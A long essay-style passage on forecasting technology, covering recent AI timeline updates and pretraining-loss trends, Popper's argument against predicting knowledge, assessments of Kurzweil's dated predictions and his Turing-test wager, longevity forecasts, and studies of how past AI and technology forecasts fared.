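Forecasters who measure AI systems instead of chips still need a threshold. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks the model can complete at a given success rate. The AI Futures Project used the growth in time horizons to forecast when an AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had lowered the required time horizon from three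 years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He had also cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and his forecast moved from late 2029 to mid 2028.

A threefold change is about 1.6 doublings, so on a plain exponential the new threshold alone would bring the date forward by six to nine months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to the capability, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. That measure is closer to what they want to predict, but they still have to decide how large a speedup is enough.

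### A trend that broke in 2026

Companies begin building a language model by training it to predict text, a stage called pretraining. The usual score for this stage is the loss, or log-perplexity. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the loss is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word or word fragment that actually came next, then averaging the results. A model that gave every correct fragment a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

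*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the company's record of this measure for 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI scored the models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the record. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

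A break of this size makes dates projected from the older trend badly wrong. Suppose that in February 2026 a forecaster expected some capability to appear once loss had fallen by another 0.1. The old trend line reaches that level in the late summer of 2030, and the new one in October 2026. Error bars would have been little help, because forecasters calculate them by assuming that future shocks will resemble past ones. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that trends sometimes break, but found that breaks were too small and rare to make forecasting useless. Their finding is about many technologies taken together, so it gives only limited reassurance about a forecast that depends on one of them.

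Switching to the new slope is not much safer, since it rests on less than a year of data. In Farmer and Lafond's formula, a five-year projection from a single yearly change has more than twice the error of one from 20 changes. How long the steep decline lasts also depends on what caused it. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then within a few months fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research and used its spare computing power. If so, the fast period is a temporary catch-up, and the slow period before it was also abnormal. gw treats this as the default explanation but does not claim to be certain of it.

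AI's own contribution to research is another possible cause. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, cite METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and METR's guess that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Twelve days before OpenAI published its record, they moved their forecasts for fully automated AI research to 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. If AI speeds up its own development, a constant drift is the wrong model, and the slope could steepen further. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised a third possibility, that the bend is an artefact of how OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but does not rule it out.

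Even if loss fell steadily, forecasters could not use it to date a capability without knowing the loss at which that capability appears. Mowshowitz notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, mostly through training after the pretraining stage. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which gives Anthropic's loss curve, writes that loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

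Measures of capability broke from trend at a different time. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of four measures sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, while the fourth stayed on a straight line. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat in that period, so someone who watched only loss would have missed the acceleration. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said of the loss scale, "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where".

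It is also hard to tell from a curve whether a faster period will last. In February 2026, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons and attributed the apparent exponential growth to the one-off introduction of reasoning. According to the paper, the data alone cannot rule out either curve. Two months later, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that time horizons were still growing rapidly, which counts against an early levelling-off but not against a later one.

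### Popper's argument

Breaks in a trend often begin with new ideas, and the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict those. His target in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) was historicism, the belief that history follows laws from which we can foretell its course. The preface gives the argument in a compact form:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
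2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history, to the extent that it depends on the growth of knowledge.

Popper defends the second premise on logical grounds, writing that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". To predict a theory in full, someone has to state it, and anyone who can state it already has it. He extends this to machines, arguing that no predictor can work out its own future results in advance, because it will have reached them by the time it finishes the calculation. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated the point with a Stone Age man who predicts the invention of the wheel. When a companion asks what a wheel is, the man describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, and in doing so invents it.

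The story works because the man predicts a design. If he had said that people would one day move heavy loads overland with much less effort, he would have predicted a capability without inventing anything. Similarly, spectators can predict that a chess grandmaster will beat a beginner even if they can't predict any of her moves. Popper's logic rules out explaining in full how a future invention will work, but not predicting that some invention will do a given job.

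Vinge relied on this gap. According to Fisher and Severini, he argued in 1983 that people could be more certain of the singularity than of the technical process leading to it, a process he said "cannot yet be predicted" and was "not important". His argument is coherent if many routes could lead to the singularity. With five independent routes that each have a 40% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. But the routes may share an obstacle. If there is a 30% chance that one blocks all five, the figure drops to 65%. Only someone who knows a good deal about the process can judge how likely such an obstacle is.

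A forecaster also needs evidence that the capability is possible, and sometimes that evidence comes only with the knowledge that is still missing. Alchemists could describe their goal exactly, but no amount of chemistry would have turned lead into gold. There is better evidence that human-level AI is possible, because the brain shows that a physical system can be intelligent. But birds had shown for thousands of years that flight was possible, and nobody could have used them to predict that aeroplanes would arrive in 1903.

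Popper's second premise, that we cannot predict the future growth of scientific knowledge, is too strong if it applies to the pace of progress as well as its content. Farmer and Lafond's model used no information about the inventions behind its cost curves, yet it described the errors of thousands of forecasts reasonably well.

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Karl Popper objected to forecasts that extrapolate trends, because a trend is not a law. Unlike a law, which holds without exception, a trend lasts only as long as the conditions that sustain it. Moore's law, for example, has depended on a growing research effort. Popper's own example was population growth, which he thought could change within a decade after persisting for thousands of years. The book appeared three years before von Foerster's doomsday paper and eleven years before the world population growth rate peaked.

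His argument most weakens predicted dates that depend on one or two large ideas. A new method can change both how much computing a capability needs and the trend being projected. The trend changed sharply for DNA sequencing, the noisiest of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $95 million in 2001 to $7 million in late 2007. Laboratories then switched to machines that read millions of fragments at once, and by late 2011 the cost was below $8,000. Extending the earlier trend from 2007 would have put that price in about 2023.

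## How Kurzweil's dated predictions turned out

Farmer and Lafond could check a forecast by looking up a price. Most of Kurzweil's predictions are about what people would own or do by a certain year, so checking them takes more judgement. The largest set is in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 in the present tense. The first two of those years have passed, and several people have scored his predictions, with results ranging from 7% to 94% correct.

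### What counts as correct

In his chapter on 2009, Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, while local roads would still be mostly conventional. Only the second claim was right, so he scores one out of two if the claims are counted separately and zero if they are counted as a single prediction. The second claim was also nearly worthless as a forecast, because few people in 1999 expected anyone to rebuild every street within ten years.

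In the same chapter, Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, marked this correct, citing music players worn as pins, computers in hearing aids and a range of jackets with up to 24 hidden pockets for gadgets. Counting a phone in a pocket as "embedded" is generous, and "commonly" could mean anything from on sale somewhere to worn by most people.

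He also predicted that the fastest supercomputer of 2009 would perform 20 petaflops, or 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. The fastest machine that November reached about 1.8 petaflops. IBM was already building a 20-petaflop machine, which began operating in 2012. Kurzweil called the prediction off by a few years, while a critic he quotes called it "wildly, laughably wrong". Both were describing the same error, because an elevenfold shortfall equals about three and a half years of growth at the annual doubling Kurzweil expected.

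### The predictions for 2009

Kurzweil counted 147 predictions for 2009 in the book. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong, and combined the first two groups to get 127, or 86%. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reported that nine months earlier he had counted only 108 predictions in the same book and put 102 of them, or 94%, in those two groups.

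Kurzweil called a prediction "essentially correct" if it would probably come true within a year or two. He defended the category with a scene from a film he was making, in which an AI fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. Anyone who had bet against him would collect the money, but he asked whose vision of the future would have been right, since his critics expected him to be wrong by decades or centuries.

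That is a fair reply to someone who thinks no machine will ever pass, but a weaker defence of a method promoted for getting the timing right. In the same document, Kurzweil writes that most inventions fail because they come too early or too late, and that he began studying trends to avoid this. An inventor who relied on his book to launch a product in 2009 would have been three years too early if the market appeared in 2012.

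His scores also depend on broad definitions. He scored "Most portable computers do not have keyboards" as correct by counting cameras and music players as computers. For the claim that people would typically have a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies, he counted the printer on the desk and noted that a single device might soon contain eight computers because its processor would have eight cores.

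In *IEEE Spectrum*, the science journalist John Rennie makes two main complaints. The first is that Kurzweil's clearest successes were not very original. Admirers often cite his 1990 prediction that society would use networked computers for everyday tasks, but by 1987 the French were already using almost three million Minitel terminals to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers. The second is that Kurzweil reads his own words loosely or literally as it suits him. He defended a prediction about displays that project images into the eye by pointing out that he had never said they would be common. Yet he had said that three-dimensional chips would be common, and he counted that prediction as correct when they were still a niche product. Rennie cites a 2008 market survey projecting that they would reach only about 6% of the non-memory chip market by 2015.

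The complaint about originality affects how much credit Kurzweil deserves, but not whether he was right. Successful predictions also tend to look obvious afterwards. The complaint about wording is more damaging because it affects his accuracy score.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, wanted a score that did not depend on Kurzweil's reading of his own words. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he split the chapter into 172 statements and recruited volunteers online. Eighteen people offered, and nine rated the statements on a five-point scale from true to false. Each rater received the statements in a different random order.

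Armstrong's instructions dealt with most of the problems above. He told volunteers to ask what a reader in 1999 would have understood by a word such as "routinely", and whether believing the prediction would have helped that reader make money. They were not to give ambiguous statements the benefit of the doubt or mark down trivial ones. He also allowed two extra years, so anything true by 2011 counted.

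The nine volunteers made 531 judgements: 146 true, 82 weakly true, 58 undecided, 73 weakly false and 172 false. Overall, 43% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. A second group of volunteers, who chose which statements to mark, was harsher. Armstrong reports that they marked 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. He concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself.

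In the favourable half of that verdict, Armstrong reasons that 50% is better than guessing because a specific prediction can fail in many more ways than it can succeed. This is reasonable, but nobody knows how well guessing would have done. To find out, someone would have had to ask other well-informed people in 1999 which of the same statements they believed.

### The predictions for 2019

Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with the chapter on 2019, which he divided into 105 statements. Of 46 volunteers with valid email addresses, 34 sent back their marks, and 24 of them marked every statement. They made 3,078 judgements in all:

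| Verdict | Share of judgements |
|---|---|
| True | 12% |
| Weakly true | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 10% |
| Weakly false | 15% |
| False | 50% |

The volunteers rated Kurzweil's prediction that a human underclass would continue to be an issue as the most accurate, with an average mark of 1.3 on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false). The prediction sounds trivial, although Armstrong defends it by arguing that many people in 1999 expected something closer to utopia. The second most accurate, at 1.4, was the more impressive prediction that people would try to protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption, but that databases would still record almost every move they made.

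Five of Kurzweil's predictions, all from his account of virtual reality, were judged plainly false by every volunteer who marked them. He predicted that by 2019 telephone calls would include three-dimensional images projected through displays worn on the eye, and that people would be unable to tell whether someone was physically present. An "all-enveloping tactile environment" would be widely available and fully convincing, and couples would often prefer to meet in it even when they were in the same place.

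Elsewhere the volunteers disagreed a good deal. The standard deviation of the marks for a statement averaged 0.97, on a measure that would be 0 if everyone agreed, 1.4 if the marks were spread evenly over the scale and 2 if half the volunteers said true and half said false. They disagreed most about whether computing was so widespread that a student without a computer rarely had a problem (1.7), and next most about whether electronic memory had "fully replaced" rotating disks (1.6). People who knew the facts could still interpret "rarely" and "fully" differently.

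The drop from 43% to 24% overstates how much worse Kurzweil did at the longer range, because volunteers in 2013 could count anything that came true up to two years late, while those in 2020 had to judge the world as it was in 2019. The 105 statements are also far from independent. When convincing virtual reality failed to appear, every statement about what people would do in it failed too, so one wrong prediction about a technology counted against him several times.

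### Why the totals differ

The software engineer Dan Luu found the lowest accuracy rate, 7%, when he checked a list of Kurzweil's predictions on Wikipedia. An article had cited that list as evidence for the 86% claim. Luu thinks Kurzweil went wrong by expecting exponential growth almost everywhere and overstating his evidence to fit that expectation.

The 7% and the 86% come from different lists and different judges, so they do not measure the same thing. Comparing Kurzweil with Armstrong's first group is more useful, since both marked the 2009 predictions from the same book. Timing cannot explain the gap between them, because Armstrong's two extra years cover most of the predictions Kurzweil called essentially correct. Partial credit cannot explain it either, because Kurzweil called 78% of his predictions *entirely* correct, while the volunteers marked 27% as true without qualification.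 Some of the difference may come from how each divided the text, but most of it has to come from how they read the predictions and what they believed about the world in 2009.

Both assessments may have been biased. Kurzweil was grading his own predictions, and some of the volunteers may not have known about products that already existed. Armstrong could have tested for bias by giving some volunteers the opposite of each statement, for example that intelligent roads were not in use. If the percentages of volunteers who accepted a statement and its opposite added up to more than 100%, the volunteers would have been too ready to agree.

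How a passage is divided into claims affects its score even when everyone agrees on the facts. If a passage makes three independent claims, each with a 60% chance of being right, marking them separately gives an average score of 60%, but all three will be right only 22% (0.6³) of the time. There was a similar gap in the marks for ten passages that Armstrong picked at random and assessed himself before he recruited anyone. He found five of them true to some extent, while a reader who required every part to be right accepted only one or two of the same ten.

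### Right but early?

Kurzweil's defenders often say that his predictions are right except for their dates. This could mean at least two things. If everything arrives ten years late, his predictions for 2019 should be mostly true by 2029. If everything takes twice as long as he expects, twenty years become forty, and they should be mostly true by 2039. Either way, a good number of them should have come true by late 2026. The results are mixed for five predictions that had not come true as described in 2019, though five hand-picked cases cannot establish how often his predictions come true late.

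Kurzweil's most accurate prediction was that people would routinely use translating machines in conversation. Phones and earphones now translate speech within seconds, and Apple added the feature to its AirPods in September 2025. The technology he described arrived about six years late, and it is arguable whether people use it routinely.

He also predicted that most interaction with computers would take place through gestures and spoken conversation. Hundreds of millions of people now converse with AI assistants, which would have seemed a bold forecast in 1999. But they mostly type, and office workers still use keyboards. Spoken conversation with machines also lags behind text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges correctly identified 84% of the dialogues between a person and a machine. This doesn't count against Kurzweil, who had not said that spoken assistants would be indistinguishable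 from people by 2019, but his claim about *most* interaction is still false.

The touch environment Kurzweil predicted does not exist. Headsets show convincing three-dimensional scenes and their controllers vibrate, but no product on sale reproduces touch over the whole body. In 2025, Google and HP released a system for three-dimensional video calls. It costs about $25,000, sits on a desk and is meant for company meeting rooms.

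Kurzweil expected nearly all roads to have automated driving systems by 2019, and people to be banned from driving on highways. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American and Chinese cities, but nearly all of the computing is done in the car. Anyone who invested in road equipment because of this prediction would have lost money, even though driverless cars did arrive.

The last of the five is the disappearance of rotating disks. They have gone from phones and most laptops, but data centres still keep much of the world's data on them because disks are cheaper per byte.

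Seven years after the predicted date, one of the five predictions is roughly true, one is half true and three are false. A reader of Armstrong's results had noticed a similar pattern by 2020. Kurzweil's predictions about software, such as speech recognition and the wide use of neural networks, were coming true late, while he had overestimated how much hardware and biology would change. A single correction for lateness would therefore be too large for some of his predictions and far too small for others.

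Kurzweil's score will probably rise with time, because most of his predictions are that something will exist or be common, and inventions rarely disappear once they have spread. Even a poor forecaster's score would rise this way, so the rise is weak evidence of foresight unless Kurzweil's defenders specify beforehand how late a prediction can come true and still count. Some predictions do not stay true. Kurzweil predicted that most meetings and most contact between teachers and students would take place remotely. Both predictions were false in 2019 and briefly true in many countries in 2020 because of the pandemic, before most pupils returned to school.

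The defence also casts doubt on his best-known prediction, made in 1999, of human-level AI in 2029. A ten-year delay would move the date to 2039, and doubling the time from 1999 would move it to 2059. Recent progress in AI makes both dates look too pessimistic, but anyone who uses a general delay to excuse the predictions for 2019 cannot then treat 2029 as reliable.

### The wager with Mitchell Kapor

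In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The bet is still open, and the Long Now Foundation, a non-profit that promotes long-term thinking, administers it. The $20,000 stake will go, with interest, to an organisation the winner chooses.

Alan Turing never specified how long the conversation should last or how skilled the judges should be. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, gives the rules for the bet:

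1. A committee of three, consisting of Kurzweil, Kapor and a third person or their stand-ins, picks three judges and three people, called foils, whom the judges do not know.
2. Each judge interviews the computer and the three foils by text message for two hours each. One trial therefore takes 24 hours of interviews, and a session has at least three trials.
3. Each judge decides whether each candidate is a human or a machine, and ranks all four from least to most human.
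4. The computer passes if at least two judges take it for a human and its median rank is at least as high as that of two of the foils.

The ranking makes the test quite demanding. Without ties, even a machine indistinguishable from a person would finish in the top two of four only half the time. Ties count in its favour, so its chances are better than even, but it could still fail a trial through bad luck.

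Several machines have passed easier versions of the Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had interrogators exchange messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then say which was the human. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from an online panel and analysed 1,023 of these games. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73% of its games and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 in 56%.

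The researchers told both systems to play a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. When told only to convince the interrogator that they were human, GPT-4.5 won 36% and LLaMa 38%. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, won 23%, which shows that the interrogators were not just guessing.

The interrogators did not press very hard. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They did best when they said something bizarre to see the reaction or tried to override the system's instructions, but few did either. They also probably knew less about what to look for than judges picked by the wager's committee would.

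The wager gives each judge two hours with each candidate, 24 times as long as in the five-minute games, and the extra time can make judges much more accurate. Without the character instructions, interrogators identified the person correctly in 64% of the games against GPT-4.5. If a two-hour interview worked like 24 independent five-minute games and the judge went with the majority, that accuracy would rise to about 92%. The true gain would be smaller because stretches of one conversation are not independent. A system that misleads its judges might also keep doing so, and models have improved greatly since GPT-4.5.

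A later experiment, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), tested a model in Finnish, where the researchers had expected imitation to be harder for it. In 36 games, the judges were right in 17, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. The model met the standard the researchers had set in advance, but 36 games are too few to rule out that judges can spot the machine about two times in three.

None of these tests followed the rules of the wager, which remains open. Kurzweil has been stricter about what counts as a pass than his scoring of the 2009 predictions might suggest. In 2014 the organisers of a contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old boy, had passed the Turing test. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil rejected the claim, published a transcript to show how poor the program was, and said he expected a long period of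 dubious announcements. Such headlines have continued, including *AI has passed the Turing test* in June 2026 (Rao, 2026).

Forecasters think Kurzweil will probably win his wager. In *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, Barnett (2020) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus, who have given it an 85% chance. On a related question about a long test with well-informed judges who try to expose the machine, their median date was May 2029. That implies a chance only somewhat above 50% of success before 2030, so the forecasters either considered the wager's test easier or were not very consistent.

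### Longevity escape velocity

Kurzweil has moved his date for longevity escape velocity, unlike his date for the Turing test. In his 2001 essay he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year, which implied a date of 2011. By 2016 he was giving 2029. In July 2026, Gefen (2026) reported in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* that Kurzweil expected it around 2032.

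Luu complained that the date was receding by more than a year per year. This was true from 2001 to 2016, when it receded by 18 years. Over the next ten years it receded by only three, so the forecast now has a real deadline about six years away.

Kurzweil's 2001 starting figure for yearly gains in life expectancy was too high. Luu points out that life expectancy was rising by about 0.2 years per year in the United States, 0.3 worldwide, and 0.1 among the groups that already lived longest. The worldwide figure was a poor guide to what was possible, because much of the gain came from poorer countries catching up.

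A standard rule about mortality shows how far there is to go. In adults, the risk of dying roughly doubles with every eight years of age, which is a rise of about 9% per year:

death rate at age x = A·e^(bx), with b = (ln 2)/8 ≈ 0.087

For someone's remaining life expectancy to stay the same as she ages, death rates at every adult age would have to fall by about 8% every year, enough to cancel their rise with age. By the same formula, a gain in life expectancy of 0.2 years per year corresponds to a fall of less than 2% a year, and a gain of 0.1 to a fall of less than 1%. Medicine would therefore have to reduce death rates roughly five to ten times as fast as it did when Kurzweil made his first forecast.

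Kurzweil expects AI to accelerate biology. As Gefen explains his argument, computers can scan millions of possible drugs, find new biological targets and simulate treatments, so biology will speed up as computing did. He does not promise immortality, since people would still die of accidents, violence and infections. Researchers are working on some of what he describes, including partial reprogramming, which tries to return damaged cells to a younger state. But most of this work is still in cell studies, animal experiments or early human trials, and much of it targets particular diseases rather than ageing in general.

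Many ageing researchers doubt even slower versions of the forecast. In 2024 the epidemiologist S. Jay Olshansky and three colleagues examined death rates since 1990 in the United States, Hong Kong and the eight countries with the longest-lived populations. They found that gains in life expectancy had slowed, and judged radical life extension implausible this century unless scientists learn to slow ageing itself. Kurzweil predicts such a breakthrough, so past trends don't rule out his forecast. Timing is a bigger problem for it, because new drugs usually spend most of a decade in human trials. Unless AI shortens those trials, most treatments that could transform national death rates by 2032 would already have to be in them.

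## How other dated predictions of AI and longer life turned out

Other people predicted dates for human-level AI and the end of ageing before Kurzweil did, and many of their deadlines have passed. Alan Turing and the economist Herbert Simon were among the founders of AI research, and Shane Legg co-founded the company that became Google DeepMind. K. Eric Drexler popularised nanotechnology in the 1980s and expected it to lead to assemblers, machines that would build objects molecule by molecule. Aubrey de Grey, a British gerontologist, proposes to treat ageing by repairing the damage that builds up in the body. FM-2030, an Iranian-American transhumanist born Fereidoun Esfandiary in 1930, renamed himself after the year he would turn 100.

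| Forecaster | Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | Machines fool 30% of judges by 2000 | Missed, achieved by 2025 |
| Simon, 1965 | Machines can do any work a man can do by 1985 | Missed |
| Good, 1965 | A machine far cleverer than any person, more probably than not, by 2000 | Missed |
| Moravec, 1988 | Enough computing for a humanlike machine costs $10 million before 2010 and $1,000 by 2030 | Both early |
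| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
| Drexler, 1995 | A molecular assembler by 2015 | Missed |
| FM-2030, before 2000 | People are ageless by 2030 | Open, though he died in 2000 |
| de Grey, 2004 | Rejuvenation works in mice within 10 years, perhaps in people within 20 | Missed |
| Legg, 2011 | Human-level AI around 2028 | Open |

The only successful prediction so far is about hardware. In 1988 Moravec thought a humanlike machine would need about 10¹³ calculations per second. In 2003 Virginia Tech built a computer that fast from 1,100 Apple desktop machines for about $5 million, and by 2017 a graphics card costing less than $1,000 was just as fast. But nobody in 2003 knew how to make such a computer behave like a person. Moravec was right about the hardware trend, but his threshold was little help in predicting when humanlike machines would arrive.

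De Grey's prediction failed at its first step. Writing for the BBC in 2004, he expected every part of his programme to be working in mice within ten years. In 2023, the foundation he now runs began testing combinations of treatments on about a thousand mice. He has blamed slow progress on a lack of money. He may be right, but nobody can check a date that depended on money donors did not give.

A list of famous predictions is a poor guide to how often forecasters fail, since some predictions are famous partly because they failed. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists 23 people whose deadlines passed unmet, all but one of whom expected AI too soon. Because the list includes only misses, it shows the direction of the errors but not how common they were. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) also includes successes, but it chooses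 the "loudest" predictions. It had settled five of them by September 2026. The prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 came true. The other four failed, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

A fairer measure requires collecting predictions without regard to how they turned out. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) came close. It used a database of 257 AI predictions that two researchers had gathered from the literature since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the prediction was a range and the 50% year if it gave a probability.

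The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. But the predictions clustered in how far ahead they placed human-level AI, with 34 of the 95 putting it 16 to 25 years after the time of writing. The 15 predictions that had already failed clustered in a similar way. One popular explanation is that a date about twenty years away is close enough to make a researcher's work seem important, but far enough away that a failed prediction won't embarrass the researcher before retirement.

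A forecaster can also be honest in always predicting a date twenty years away. Someone who thinks AI depends on an idea that has the same 3.4% chance of coming each year should always give a median of about twenty years, however long the wait has already been. But this amounts to saying that the event cannot be dated.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. This became one of their best-known findings, but it was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public dataset had no column for expertise, only one for predictions that rested on "expert authority". That column had 62 entries, the same as the number of experts in the paper, but it recorded how people had reached a date, not whether they were experts. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared in both the expert and non-expert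 groups. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the error only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecasters' actual occupations:

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
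| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different, but the data include only 13 AGI researchers, so each one accounts for about eight percentage points. They may be more optimistic because they know more about AGI than other AI researchers do, or because people who already thought AGI was near chose the field.

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the data, with 65 predictions left after removing duplicates, survey results and some biased entries. The median of Armstrong's single-year dates was 2030 both before and after the cleaning. AI Impacts also compared public statements with surveys of similar people and found that the survey dates were roughly a decade later. People who volunteer a date in public are probably those with something exciting to say, so public predictions lean early even if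 they are sincere.

### Rescue within a lifetime

In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, looked up colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would copy their minds onto computers. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who worked with her, each had chosen a date close to their own seventieth birthday. Kevin Kelly later named the pattern the Maes–Garreau law, after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. According to this law, people tend to predict that a favourable technology will arrive at the last moment it could still save them.

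Some transhumanist dates do fit. FM-2030 made his predicted date part of his name. Kurzweil, born in 1948, will be 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045, so he will probably live to see whether his singularity forecast is right only if his forecast about ageing comes true.

The larger dataset doesn't support the law. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. If the predictions had been spread evenly from thirty years before the expected death to thirty years after it, about 17% would have fallen that close, or roughly three fewer. AI Impacts tested whether older forecasters expected a shorter wait, as they would if people predicted rescue at the end of their lives. The correlation between age and predicted waiting time was −0.017, practically zero.

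Both tests used predicted dates for human-level AI. Maes had asked about copying minds, which would save the forecaster from death much more directly. Nobody has tested a large collection of predicted dates for mind copying or the end of ageing, so the law may hold for those. Even if it does, that is only a reason to examine the argument behind a date more closely, since a person who badly wants something to happen by 2045 can still have good grounds for expecting it.

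### Long-range forecasts of other technologies

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of one hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. Muehlhauser (2016) recounts in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* that the engineer Richard Albright later asked eight people with scientific and industrial backgrounds to rate each item on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?". The panel judged about 45% of the items accurate. The highest-rated items included cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business, and the lowest-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

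Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates. That wording may have been loose, but Muehlhauser checked it against the book's second list, which has 25 "less likely" innovations. The book describes these as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, so their odds were at most five to one in favour, or 83%. Kahn and Wiener must therefore have thought the hundred items on the main list were more than 83% likely, which means they were badly overconfident.

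In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) reviews forecasts made in 1967 and reports that about 80% of those about computers and communication were correct, compared with 50% or less in each of the other eight fields, which included health and biotechnology. He thinks computing was easier to forecast because its costs were already falling steadily and its capabilities rising. This fits the later work on cost curves and suggests that Kurzweil's dates for computing deserve more trust than his dates for ageing. But nobody recorded what other informed people expected in 1967, so some of the correct computing forecasts may have been easy to make.

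The lack of such comparisons is one reason Luke Muehlhauser, then at Open Philanthropy, concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that past forecasts of ten years or more can teach us very little. He wanted to know how far to trust such forecasts when making grants. Many were too vague to score. A 1964 forecast predicted a central data storage facility with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991, which came true in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, and in the best-known studies nobody seems to have planned to check the results.

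The psychologist Philip Tetlock's large study of expert political judgement avoided most of these faults, but it is still weak evidence about long-range forecasts. When Tetlock published the results in 2005, few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due. People often cite the study as proof that experts do no better than chance beyond five years, but accuracy had fallen less by the five-year mark than Muehlhauser had expected.

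Muehlhauser commissioned a further study, in which Mullins analysed 423 forecasts made at least ten years ahead. Forecasts based on trends were more accurate than those based on expert opinion, and events arrived early about as often as late. An earlier study by Fye (2013) also found errors in both directions. There is therefore no general rule that forecast technologies arrive later than predicted, and the tendency to expect things too soon may be specific to bold predictions about AI.

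Fye also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. If so, skill at one task does not guarantee skill at the other. Mullins found that forecasts at every range beat an uninformed guess, whereas Fye found that long-term forecasts did worse than random guesses. Muehlhauser was not convinced by how either study defined a guess.

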